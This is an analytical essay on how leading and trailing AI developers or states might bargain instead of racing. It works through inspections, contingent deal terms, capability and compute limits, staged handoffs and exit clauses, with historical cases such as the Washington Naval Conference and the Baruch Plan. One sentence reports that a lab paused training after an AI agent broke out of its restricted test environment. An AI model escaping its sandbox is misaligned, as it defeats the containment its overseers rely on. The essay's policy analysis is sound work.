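Disclosure can also change the odds it was meant to reveal, because a rival may learn from proof of a capability how to match it. If the two sides would race without disclosure but settle at the midpoint of the range after it, the leader gains by disclosing only if disclosure lowers its chance of winning by less than 10 points, the same amount it would lose by racing.

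Inspections can reveal targets as well as methods. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states avoid arms control because access good enough to catch a cheat may also show the inspecting side how to win a war. They find the usual explanation, that states fear secret cheating, incomplete because a state could remove that fear by letting its rival inspect.

This can rule out a deal. In one example, both sides put the leader's chance of winning at 75 per cent and agree that it will keep 75 of 100 points. If the leader cheats and nobody notices, it wins all 100. If the laggard catches it, the race resumes and the leader expects 65. Spies and satellites would catch a cheat 40 per cent of the time, so the leader cheats, because cheating brings it 86 points on average and keeping the deal brings it 75.

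Inspectors can raise the chance of detection, but they may also reveal information about the leader's data centres that helps the laggard. Suppose each extra percentage point of detection moves the odds of a resumed race one point in the laggard's favour. Cheating stops being worthwhile for the leader when the chance of detection reaches about 53 per cent, but by then the laggard has gained 13 points. The laggard can now expect 28 from breaking the deal and 25 from keeping it, so it leaves. No other split that the leader would accept solves the problem. If the inspections revealed half as much, a detection rate of 57 per cent would deter the leader, and the laggard would expect 24 from breaking the deal, so both would keep it.

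Coe and Vaynman find the same conflict in arms races that account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over the past two centuries. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections even though it had no weapons programme to hide, because it thought the United States would use what the inspectors learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly agreed to limit weapons that each could monitor from outside.

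Frontier AI seems likely to be a hard case. The same data centre may serve ordinary customers, train the next model and do military work, so inspectors checking one of these activities could learn about all of them. An article in War on the Rocks applies Coe and Vaynman's argument to AI and adds another difficulty. Some nuclear agreements rested partly on each side's acceptance that the other could destroy it. If an AI race might give the winner a lasting monopoly, the sides may have no such balance to preserve.

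### Disclosure with conditions attached

A leader might accept inspections if it could be sure beforehand how its rival would use the results. Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton study this possibility in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2022). In their example, a country has two secrets, the strength of its army and the location of a weak point. Inspectors measuring the army would also find the weak point. Letting them in risks a surprise attack, but if the country keeps them out, its rival may underestimate it and make an offer so low that it leads to war.

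DiGiovanni and Clifton let each side make commitments that depend on the other's. The country can promise to reveal everything, but only to a rival that has bound itself to make a fair offer and not to exploit the weak point. They prove that, under certain conditions, such commitments let both sides avoid all the waste that secrets would otherwise cause, without a mediator.

The same idea works when the leader may be strong or weak. Suppose the laggard thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the leader is strong. The laggard's best final offer is 50, which brings it 40 points on average but starts a race whenever the leader is strong. It could instead bind itself to offer 82 to a leader that proves its strength and 52 to any other. A strong leader then gets 82 instead of the 80 it would get by racing, and a weak one gets 52 instead of 50. The laggard gets 42 on average, and there is never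 a race. Fey and Ramsay showed that no bargaining procedure could guarantee that there would be no race at 20 per cent, but here the leader can prove its strength and the laggard can't lower its offer after seeing the proof.

The commitment is hard to make binding. DiGiovanni and Clifton consider computer programs that can read each other's code, so each can check what the other will do. Governments can't inspect one another's intentions this way. The secure hardware that some researchers propose for testing models might help, because it could release an agreed test result and keep everything else sealed, but it couldn't stop a government from using that result to demand better terms.

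### What the Americans knew in Washington

A side may also learn its rival's secrets without permission. This happened at the Washington Naval Conference, which met from November 1921 to February 1922 to stop a race in battleships and other large warships. On the first day, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that the United States, Britain and Japan limit these ships in the ratio 10 to 10 to 6, but Japan wanted 7 for itself.

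American codebreakers under Herbert Yardley were reading the cables between Tokyo and its delegation. On 28 November, Tokyo told the delegates to avoid a clash with the United States. They could fall back to 6.5 if necessary, and should try hard to avoid 6, but could accept it as a last resort if they won limits on fortifications in the Pacific. Yardley's office decoded the message within days. Hughes held out for 6, and in December Japan agreed. In return, Japan kept the *Mutsu*, a new battleship that Hughes had wanted it to scrap, and the United States promised not to build new fortifications in the Philippines or Guam.

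The cable showed the Americans roughly where Japan's range of acceptable deals ended. A negotiator without this knowledge has to make a generous offer or risk having a tougher one rejected, like the laggard that doesn't know whether the leader is strong or weak. Hughes could ask for the worst terms Japan would accept with little fear that the talks would collapse. This made a deal more likely and moved it towards the American end of the range. Japan got 37.5 per cent of the two countries' combined tonnage in these ships at 10 to 6, instead of the 41 per cent it would have had at 10 to 7.

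Hughes might have got the same terms without the codebreakers. He had proposed 6 before Yardley's office read the November cable, and Japan knew that the United States could afford to build many more ships. The cable probably helped him most by making it easier to refuse a compromise at 6.5.

Espionage also made the agreement easier to enforce. Coe and Vaynman point out that the limits covered only the largest warships, which each country could count through its own intelligence, so no country had to admit inspectors. Outsiders can use similar methods to count data centres, but not to measure the abilities of the models inside them.

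Yardley published the story in 1931, and his book sold widely in Japan. Many Japanese naval officers had resented the ratio from the start, and in December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty. The book can't have been the main reason, but it gave opponents of the treaty evidence that the other side had known Japan's position during the negotiations. A laggard that later discovered spies in its lab might similarly resent a handoff it had agreed to. A side with good intelligence also has less reason to want mutual disclosure, since it would have to reveal its own secrets to learn things it already knows.

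## Deals that do not require agreement on who is ahead

Disclosure can reveal too much, and it would not settle every disagreement. The leader and the laggard might still reach a deal if they could find terms that suit them both before they know who is right about the lead.

### Letting a later measurement decide

A contingent term makes each side's share depend on something they will measure later. Each side accepts the term because it trusts its own forecast, much as two people can bet on a match without agreeing on who will win.

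Suppose both sides agree that a twelve-month lead would give the leader a 90 per cent chance of winning a race, and that a three-month lead would give it a 60 per cent chance. The leader is sure its lead is twelve months, but the laggard is sure it is three. As before, each side would lose 10 points by racing. The leader therefore wants at least 80 of the 100 points, but the laggard will concede at most 70, so no fixed split satisfies both.

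They could instead have inspectors measure the lead, and agree that the leader gets 85 points if it is longer than six months and 65 if it is shorter. The leader expects to get 85 and the laggard expects to keep 35, each five more than they expect from racing. Both prefer this to any fixed share for the leader between 65 and 85. The laggard would refuse anything higher, and the leader would refuse anything lower.

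Both sides can expect to do better under these terms than by racing even if neither is certain how long the lead is. If the leader is 80 per cent sure that its lead is the long one, it expects 81 points from these terms and 74 from racing. A laggard that puts the chance of a long lead at 10 per cent expects 33 points from the terms and 27 from racing.

Both sides would also have a reason to comply after the measurement, because each would do better under the deal than by racing. If the lead proves long, the leader gets 85 under the deal and could expect 80 from racing, while the laggard gets 15 and could expect nothing from racing. If the lead proves short, the leader gets 65 under the deal and could expect 50 from racing, while the laggard gets 35 and could expect 30.

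This holds only if a long lead is worth what both sides expected. Suppose the leader turns out to be decisively ahead, so that it has a 99 per cent chance of winning a race and racing would now use up only 2 points. It can expect 97 points from racing, so it would rather race than leave the laggard 15. This is the commitment problem again, and a contingent term is especially exposed to it because it is carried out after power has shifted. The leader could put the laggard's minimum share out of its own reach before the measurement, for example by placing chips in a third country, but the laggard would have to believe that the leader couldn't take them back.

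Contingent terms also work much better for disagreements about the size of a lead than for disagreements about its value. If both sides expect a six-month lead and disagree only about what it will win, measuring the lead gives them nothing to bet on. Only running the race would fully test whether the lead is decisive, but they could bet on a related question, such as whether AI progress will double in speed within a year. A leader that expects its lead to compound would take that bet, and a laggard that doesn't might take the other side.

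The measurement can also be wrong. One estimate puts DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag at two months and another puts it at eight. With a six-month threshold, the choice between them would alone have moved 20 points from one side to the other. A sliding scale would reduce that effect. If the leader's share rose steadily from 65 points for a three-month lead to 85 for a twelve-month lead, each extra month would add about 2.2 points, and the same choice would move 13.

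If a deal's terms depend on the measured lead, neither side would want to hide its best model, because the leader gains from a longer lead and the laggard from a shorter one. But both would want to improve their models before the measurement, so scheduling it for next year would give them a reason to race until then. Inspectors could avoid this by measuring the lead as it stood on the day of signing, even if they finished the work much later.

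For years, Microsoft and OpenAI had an agreement with a term that depended on a future event. According to Willison (2026), Microsoft would have lost its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The clause appeared to end on 27 April 2026. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expected to have an internal system the company would call AGI by the end of that year. The two companies may have had other reasons to drop the clause, but a term like this is easier to keep while the event is far away, because neither side can yet see that it is about to lose.

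### A promise to step aside

A party can also promise to act once some condition holds. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", and OpenAI would work out the details case by case. This is what the trailing party would promise in a handoff deal, but OpenAI offered it in advance and asked for nothing in return.

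The charter doesn't name anyone to judge whether a rival meets the condition. OpenAI would presumably have to decide whether the rival was careful enough, how likely it was to succeed and whether it would do so first, all without seeing the rival's unreleased models. If the rival put its own chance of success at 80 per cent and OpenAI put it at 45, OpenAI could keep competing in good faith.

Such a promise is weakest when both sides are optimistic. Two labs could make it sincerely and still keep racing because each believes that it is ahead. Altman's forecast of AGI by the end of 2026 suggests how this might happen, since a company that expects to succeed within months will rarely conclude that someone else is closer. The promise would be stronger if it named outside judges with access to both labs and replaced the estimate of success with tests.

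The clause was still in the charter on OpenAI's website as recently as August 2026. When the company restructured in October 2025, it agreed to publish the charter, which the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) describes as the principles the new for-profit corporation will use to carry out its mission. Neither party can end that agreement alone, and a San Francisco court would hear any dispute. But agreeing to publish the charter may not oblige OpenAI to act on every promise in it.

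OpenAI's more recent statements make the promise look weaker. Altman (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, left it out of *Our principles*, writing only that the company expected to need periods of collaboration with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts". Euronews (2026) took the omission to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. In September, Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, called on the company to confirm that it was still committed to the promise and to explain how it was preparing to keep it. The coalition had earlier listed the promise among those that survived the restructuring. Because the promise also has no judge or procedure, a rival would be unwise to rely on it.

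### The same limit for everyone

An absolute limit stops everyone at the same stated level of capability. Inspectors compare each lab's models with the limit instead of with a rival's models, so they don't need to know who is ahead.

In OpenAI's proposal of 30 November 2026, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits of this kind, which labs could exceed by proving that their safeguards work. Constantin reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, and that the first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models do. Altman and Brockman favour perplexity as the measure, although labs can manipulate it and it misses much of what later training adds. They don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

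A limit that is the same for everyone affects the leader and the laggard differently. Suppose the leader is 8 points ahead on a capability index, both sides gain 14 points a year, and the limit is 4 points above the leader's present level. The leader reaches the limit in about three and a half months and has to stop. The laggard catches up about seven months later. The leader has then given up its whole advantage, while the laggard has given up only the chance to overtake.

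An absolute limit lets inspectors ignore the capability gap when they check compliance, but the parties still have to consider it when they decide whether to sign, so their disagreement returns. If equal capability meant equal shares, each side would get 50 points. A laggard that expects 30 from racing would gladly sign, and would give up at most 20 points to secure the deal. A leader that expects 80 would want at least 30 points in compensation. They would be 10 points apart, as they were over a fixed split.

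A shared fear of disaster would help, as it does with other deals. If both sides thought a race had a 20 per cent chance of leaving nothing for either, and that the limit would remove this danger, the leader would expect 62 from racing and the laggard 22. The leader would then need only 12 points in compensation, and the laggard could offer up to 28.

A threshold that labs can pass by proving their safeguards restricts the leader less than a permanent ceiling. Suppose the leader reaches a threshold six months before the laggard, and each needs four months to prove its safeguards. The lead is still six months after both have passed. But if the laggard can copy the leader's safeguards and prove them in one month, the lead shrinks to three months. The leader would then have a reason to keep its safety methods secret, which could make everyone less safe.

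Companies can also restrain themselves without any agreement. In September, OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models because an agent had broken out of a restricted test environment. Constantin quotes the company as saying that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that, on the day of OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic announced it was delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks and would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Neither had to agree with anyone about who was ahead, but each risked losing ground to rivals that didn't slow down.

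Labs that agree on limits among themselves also run a legal risk. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, describes a case in which four consumers accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of breaking American competition law by agreeing to slow AI down. The complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. Limits imposed by governments would probably avoid this problem.

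Computing power is easier to limit than capability. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic steps of a computer's arithmetic. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. The training run behind DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so a new run of that size would be banned. States could keep using existing models, but Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would lose its technological lead under their plan, because they think superintelligence is dangerous enough to justify this.

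A limit on computing power would reduce a lead based on chips more than one based on better training methods. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. If that trend holds, a lab whose secret methods were a year ahead could get as much from a permitted training run as its rivals would from one three times as large. The draft therefore also bans research that would advance AI towards superintelligence, and relies on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to enforce the ban. A state that feared its rival had better secret methods would have to trust those checks before signing.

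Finke also starts from a limit on computing power but thinks limits on capability itself could be more accurate, for example a ban on systems that can copy themselves without human help. However, nobody has defined levels of capability in a way that withstands deliberate manipulation, and governments may disagree about which abilities are too valuable to restrict.

### Signing before anyone knows who will lead

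Two sides have less to disagree about before either has a lead. Suppose each thinks it has an even chance of winning a race for 100 points and would lose 10 points by racing. Each can then expect 40 points without a deal. Both would accept a deal in which whoever comes out ahead keeps 70 points and gives the other 30, because each can expect 50 from it on average, and they can sign it without measuring anything.

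Once one side moves ahead and its chance of winning reaches 90 per cent, it can expect 80 points from racing, so an agreement that lets it keep 70 no longer looks attractive. OpenAI's charter may be a small example. In 2018, when it was far from clear who would lead, the company promised to step aside. In its 2026 principles, it omits the promise and acknowledges that it has become "a much larger force in the world". An early agreement therefore needs a means of enforcement that is already in place when a leader emerges.

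The United States and China already know who leads today, but they could still settle some questions before either knows which answer would favour it. Finke recommends that they accept a limit on computing power first and decide later when to raise it. During the first five years, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limit, which the parties would have to approve. Finke's model is the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, in which states committed to research first and left binding restrictions for later. Finke reverses that order because AI moves much faster.

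Setting a first limit on AI development would postpone the argument over which safety advances justify going further, but the sides would still have to agree on that limit. The leader would also have to start making its sacrifice immediately, so it might refuse if it were sure of its advantage.

Scher and colleagues want early agreement because a deal gets harder to verify over time. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, inspectors would have to control how people use it as well as what they train next. The number of chips to track also keeps growing, and governments may start building secret data centres. A deal that both sides would accept in five years might by then be impossible to verify.

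### Handing over control in small steps

The parties can also start with small steps and learn about each other as they go. Scher and colleagues describe a six-stage path, which they present as a scenario and not a recommendation. First, the United States and China would promise not to be the first to use AI to attack critical infrastructure such as power grids, and would make limited declarations about chips and research. Next, they would exchange confidential yearly reports on what their most important systems can do and where their data centres are, without revealing model weights or algorithms. They would also announce large training runs in advance.

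In the third stage, the governments would negotiate the limits and test ways to check what chips are doing. The treaty would take effect only in the fourth stage, under a council that initially consisted of the United States and China. Amendments would need the consent of both countries. The leader would hand off control at this point, because the laggard would gain a veto over raising the limits. The last two stages cover solving the safety problems and eventually building superintelligence.

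If the earlier stages moved at that pace, each side would have seen several years of reports by the fourth stage. If the evidence showed that no deal was acceptable to both, neither would have given up any computing power by then. But they couldn't take back what they had revealed, including the locations of their data centres.

Small steps also limit what a side can gain by cheating, but they don't remove the incentive to cheat. Suppose both sides agree on a split of 75 points for the leader and 25 for the laggard, which is 10 points better for each than racing. They carry it out in five steps. In each, the leader transfers 5 points' worth of control, and the laggard then shuts down a fifth of its programme. If the laggard takes the first transfer and shuts nothing down, it gains 5 points but gives up the 10 it would gain by completing the deal. By the last step, it has only 2 points left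 to gain from completing the deal, so it would do better to take the 5-point transfer and keep the last fifth of its programme. A leader that foresaw this wouldn't make the last transfer. The fourth step would then become the last, with the same problem, and so on back to the first.

A benefit that lasts only as long as the laggard complies, such as access to the leader's models, could keep the laggard from cheating at the end. With five steps, the benefit has to be worth more than 3 points. With 25 steps, each transfer is worth 1 point, and a benefit worth just over 0.6 points is enough. This is a good reason to divide a handoff into many steps, as long as the parties can divide what they are trading.

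Even a first step that transfers no control can fail. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the two companies dropped a plan for mutual testing after it had reached the contract stage. The testing might have given each company a better idea of the other's strength.

### The right to leave

An exit clause can make a deal easier to sign because it works rather like a contingent term. In the earlier example, the leader was 80 per cent sure its lead was long, while the laggard put the chance at 10 per cent. The leader wanted at least 74 points and the laggard would concede at most 73, so they narrowly failed to agree on a fixed split. Suppose a deal gives the leader 65 points but lets it leave once inspectors have measured the lead. The leader will leave if the lead is long, expecting 80 points from racing, and stay if it is short. By its own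 estimate, the leader then expects 77 points on average, which is more than the 74 it wanted. The laggard, by its own estimate, expects 31.5 points instead of the 27 it expects without a deal.

Both would sign, although the leader would think the deal would probably collapse. They also have to ignore the value of the secrets they reveal in the meantime. If the leader loses more than 3 points from inspections, it would rather race from the start.

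Finke's terms would make leaving fairly easy. A state could withdraw on four months' notice if extraordinary events justified it. Finke chose four months because that is about the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre, so members would have time to respond if a country outside the agreement began to catch up. If no such country existed, Finke wouldn't recommend a withdrawal clause. But a leader that discovered it was far ahead might also try to use the clause, and states disagree about what justifies leaving a treaty. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many members still don't recognise the withdrawal.

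Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that is much harder to leave. It has no end date, and a state that withdraws must give 12 months' notice. During that time, it has to hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips and its equipment for making advanced chips. If it later tried to build superintelligence, the remaining members could respond with sabotage or, as a last resort, military force. Scher and colleagues also suggest stronger safeguards, such as switches that let each side permanently disable the other's chips, or putting data centres in third countries, which could seize them if their owner withdrew.

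Strict exit terms would help with the commitment problem, because a leader that left the deal would have little to race with. But under these terms, the leader in the example would no longer sign. It accepted 65 points only because it could still race if its lead proved long, and it would refuse a permanent 65 when it expected 74 from racing. Such terms therefore suit governments that already fear superintelligence more than losing a lead.

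A fixed term lies between the two. Under Finke's proposal, if the parties can't agree on conditions for raising the limit after five years, they can extend the agreement for two more years or let it end. A leader that doubts the agreement's value risks less by signing for five years than by signing permanently. But Finke warns that developers who expect no renewal could spend the final years preparing to expand, and the side with more chips would then be better placed when the limits ended.

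## Was disagreement the cause? Evidence from experiments and past bargains

Inspections and contingent terms help only if disagreement about the lead is preventing a deal. Talks can also fail because one side distrusts the other's promises, so a failure alone doesn't show which problem caused it.

### Telling the two causes apart

If disagreement is the cause, talks should fail more often when the sides' estimates are far apart, and succeed once both sides know the facts. If the commitment problem is the cause, talks should fail even when both sides know the facts. The refusing side's demands are another clue. A side that thinks its rival underrates it will ask for a larger share, while a side that doubts that its rival will keep its word will ask for guarantees, such as a veto or a requirement that the rival act first.

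| Evidence | If disagreement is the cause | If the commitment problem is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates before the talks fail | Far apart | Possibly the same |
| Result once both sides know the facts | A deal | Still no deal |
| Demands of the side that refuses | A larger share | Guarantees |

History offers some support for both. At the Washington Naval Conference, American codebreakers knew how much Japan would concede, and the two countries reached a deal. Satellites settled the argument over the missile gap in 1961, but the superpowers didn't limit their long-range missiles until 1972.

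None of these tests fully isolates disagreement as the cause. A side may demand a larger share to make up for the risk that its rival will cheat. By the time the facts come out, the balance of power has often changed, so any new talks are about a different deal. Some governments also negotiate without wanting an agreement, in which case neither cause explains much.

### Powell's case against secrets

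Fearon gave both causes equal weight, but most later mathematical work focused on private information. Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that this focus had left researchers with a poor account of long wars and a strange reading of some famous ones.

Long wars are hard to explain by disagreement, because each side learns about the other by fighting. After a few years, the two sides in a civil war usually have a good idea of each other's strength and determination, yet many go on fighting. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten. This objection is weaker for wars between states, which lasted about 15 months on average between 1816 and 1985.

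Powell's example of a strange reading is the Second World War. In the usual models of secrecy, a side that knows the least its rival will accept always prefers conceding that much to fighting. In the earlier example, a laggard that knew the leader was strong would concede 80 points, because it would get nothing by racing. But British leaders became less willing to meet Hitler's aims as they learned more about them, even though their concessions to Germany in the 1930s look at first like an attempt to find out what he would accept. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he could see no way to accommodate Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the East.

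Hitler was also unsure about Britain. On 22 August 1939, he told his commanders that the West would probably stay out of a war over Poland. Three days later he ordered the invasion for the next morning, then cancelled it within four hours, after learning that Britain had ratified its alliance with Poland and that Italy wasn't ready to fight. The news delayed the invasion by six days, to 1 September. Powell acknowledges that nobody can be sure what Hitler would have done if he had known Britain's intentions years earlier.

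Powell thinks that large, rapid shifts in power explain more. In his model, two sides divide a benefit that keeps arriving, and either can fight to settle the division permanently. Fighting destroys a fraction d of the benefit. One side's chance of winning is about to rise by Δ. If both sides care enough about the future, the declining side is sure to fight now when:

Δ × (1 − d) > d

Suppose the benefit is worth 100 points and a fight would destroy a fifth of it, much like the combined loss of 20 points in the earlier examples. Any shift of more than 25 percentage points in the chance of winning then leads to a fight. Say a laggard's chance is 40 per cent today but will be 10 per cent next year. If it fights now, through sabotage or an all-out race, it can expect 32 points (40 per cent of the remaining 80). Next year the leader could expect 72 points from fighting, so it would leave the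 laggard at most 28. The laggard therefore fights now, even though both sides agree on every number. If its chance were going to fall only to 20 per cent, the leader could leave it up to 36 points, and the laggard would do better to wait.

The leader could promise the laggard 32 points every year, but next year it would have no reason to keep the promise. A compounding lead causes this problem. Disagreement can then prevent a fight. A laggard that wrongly expects its chance of winning to fall only to 20 per cent will wait, but evidence that the lead is compounding faster than it thought could provoke it to act.

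Powell describes a second way that war can break out even when both sides agree on the facts. In 1953, President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. In Powell's model, at least one side prefers to fight if a war would destroy less than the two sides together spend on defending the peace. If a race would destroy 20 points out of every 100 but guarding against cheating would use up 25, at least one side would prefer the race. An AI deal that needed very expensive safeguards could fail this way.

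The point about long wars may not apply to AI races. Rebels and armies can learn about each other because their strength usually changes slowly. AI labs replace their best models every few months, so what a rival learns about them may soon be out of date. This rapid change keeps producing new private information, which could make an AI race last for years. But it also produces the shifts in power that Powell describes, so the length of a race is poor evidence for either cause.

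Powell expects to find some private information even in conflicts that are basically commitment problems. He also cites a mathematical result that almost any behaviour is consistent with some model of bargaining under private information, which makes it hard to rule out private information as a cause by theory alone.

### What happened in the laboratory

An experimenter can change one cause while holding the other fixed, which rarely happens in history. Quek (2017), in *Rationalist Experiments on War*, used laboratory bargaining games to measure how the commitment problem and private information each affected the frequency of conflict. The commitment problem raised it sharply, while private information made no significant difference when power was about to shift.

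The second result comes from games in which power was shifting, so private information could still matter when power is stable. If a coming shift already gives people a reason to fight, adding private information may not change many decisions. A result that isn't statistically significant also doesn't show that the effect is zero.

Quek's participants weren't national leaders, who would be very hard to recruit. Quek argues that Fearon's predictions apply to anyone making such decisions. That seems reasonable for the basic logic, though a president has advisers, rivals at home and much more to lose.

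Quek's result also says little about disagreement over decisiveness, which can persist even when neither side has a secret.

Quek studied Japan's decisions before the Pacific War to see whether the commitment result was realistic. In 1941, an American oil embargo was draining Japan's reserves while the United States built a much larger navy. Waiting would have left Japan weaker, whatever it knew about American plans. The case supports the idea that declining powers sometimes fight early, but a single case chosen to illustrate a result can't show how often they do.

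### The Baruch Plan

The closest case to a real handoff is the 1946 American offer to put atomic energy under international control. The United States was then the only country with atomic bombs. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces the idea to the physicist Niels Bohr, who urged Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944 to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and start negotiating.

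In November 1945, Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research, proposed doing this in stages. Countries would first share basic science, then accept inspections and exchange more sensitive information. The United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses only at the end. Secretary of State James Byrnes adopted a version of the plan after finding that the bomb wasn't helping him in talks with the Soviets.

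A group of consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer drafted the most detailed proposal, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946. They thought inspections alone would not be enough. They proposed a new United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, that would own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous facility. The United States would transfer its bombs and plants to the Authority in phases.

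The consultants also planned for what would happen in case the arrangement collapsed. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no state would be left with all of them. This directly addressed the commitment problem by reducing what any country could gain from seizing the plants on its territory.

Bernard Baruch, the financier whom Washington chose to present the plan, made its terms much tougher. Under his version, no country could use its Security Council veto to block punishment for atomic violations, and punishment could include atomic attack. The first step would be a survey of Soviet resources. Zaidi and Dafoe call this sequence a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States would learn Soviet secrets before giving up much itself and could then abandon the process with little loss.

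Baruch presented the plan on 14 June 1946. Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. All countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would remain. According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office, Gromyko wanted to consider measures to ensure compliance only after the ban was in place. In December, ten members of the UN commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Others saw the abstentions as an effective veto.

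### How long would the monopoly last?

Americans disagreed widely about the size of their lead over the Soviet Union. Gordin recounts in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project that built the bomb, gave three different estimates within three months in 1945. The physicists Leo Szilard, Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz expected the Soviet Union to catch up much sooner than Groves's highest estimate. The table also includes a forecast by Bush and the chemist James Conant, cited from Zaidi and Dafoe.

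| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Forecast | Implied date of a rival bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1944 | Bush and Conant | Within 4 years | By 1948 |
| September 1945 | Groves | 7 to 10 years at a normal peacetime pace | 1952–55 |
| October 1945 | Szilard | Perhaps 6 years | 1951 |
| November 1945 | Groves | Probably 15 to 20 years if the Soviets worked in complete secrecy | 1960–65 |
| 1946 | Bethe and Seitz | 5 years | 1951 |
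| September 1948 | CIA | Probably by mid-1953 | 1953 |

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, earlier than all but a few forecasters had expected. Houghton writes that the bomb took half as long as American intelligence had predicted. President Truman had thought the Soviets would "never" match the American achievement, War on the Rocks reports. The chemist Irving Langmuir, who had recently visited the Soviet Union, had thought three years might be enough, according to Time's *World War III Preview*.

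Better access to American secrets didn't produce better forecasts. Groves knew that the United States and its partners controlled 97 per cent of the world's known uranium, and he doubted that the ruined Soviet economy could build a nuclear industry. Gordin explains that these obstacles did slow the Soviets, but uranium proved more common than people thought, and Stalin could force resources into the project regardless of the suffering it caused. Most physicists gave more weight to the skill of Soviet scientists and came closer to the right date, partly because they didn't know about the uranium monopoly, which would have misled them.

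Soviet leaders had much better information about the American programme than the Americans had about the Soviet one. They had several agents inside the Manhattan Project, while the Americans had no agents in the Soviet Union. Groves knew more than anyone else about this spying but seems not to have allowed for it in his estimates.

The Soviets couldn't easily correct the American view either. In November 1947, Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov said that the secret of the bomb had "long ceased to be a secret". The first Soviet test was still almost two years away, and the Soviets had reason to claim this whether or not it was true, since it might deter an American attack. Ten months later, the CIA still estimated that the most likely date for the test was 1953.

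### Why the Baruch Plan failed

Disagreement about the lead probably made the American terms tougher. An official who expected the monopoly to last 20 years had four times as many years to give up as one who expected five. Bush and Conant, who expected other countries to catch up within four years, wanted to share scientific information and warned that too much secrecy could lead to an arms race. Anyone who believed Groves's longest estimate had less reason to hurry or compromise.

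But the main quarrels were about guarantees, because whichever side acted first would be at the other's mercy. If the survey came first, the Soviet Union would reveal its mines and factories while the United States kept its bombs. If the United States had to destroy its bombs first, it could only hope that the Soviet Union would then accept effective inspections. A week after Gromyko's speech, Smith, the American ambassador in Moscow, called inspection "the basic issue" (*The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*).

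The quarrel over the veto was also about enforcement, though Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the veto probably had no strategic value. If a great power broke the agreement, the only real punishment would be war, and a United Nations vote couldn't start or prevent one. That makes the commitment problem look worse, because removing the veto wouldn't have solved it.

If American officials had known in June 1946 that the Soviet Union would test a bomb in three years, they might have softened Baruch's terms or returned to the Acheson-Lilienthal version. They would still have had little reason to destroy their bombs before inspections began, and the Soviet Union would still have had little reason to open its territory first. A correct forecast would have given the Americans more reason to want a deal, but it would not have made either side's promises more reliable.

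The period after 1949 supports the same conclusion. Everyone now knew that both the United States and the Soviet Union had the bomb, but the two countries still didn't agree on international control. The United States tested the hydrogen bomb in 1952, and the number of nuclear weapons grew from more than 100 in 1949 to more than 10,000 by 1959. This period isn't a pure test of the commitment problem, because the hydrogen bomb created new secrets and the United States no longer had a monopoly to hand over.

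Both governments' desire for the deal is also doubtful. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by mid-1946 the American administration had given up hope and was negotiating for propaganda. The Soviet Union also wanted propaganda, along with information about the American programme. Documents in Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and Molotov followed the talks closely without necessarily thinking an agreement possible or even desirable. According to Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, most of these documents concern the last three months of 1946, so they are weaker evidence of what the two men thought when Gromyko first replied.

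Zaidi and Dafoe judge that there were more than enough causes for the failure. Of the two causes compared here, the commitment problem explains more because it accounts for the demands each side refused. Disagreement helps explain why the Americans felt able to hold out for their own terms. Neither cause would have mattered much if Stalin was determined to have a bomb whatever the United States offered.

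### The struggle for control of OpenAI

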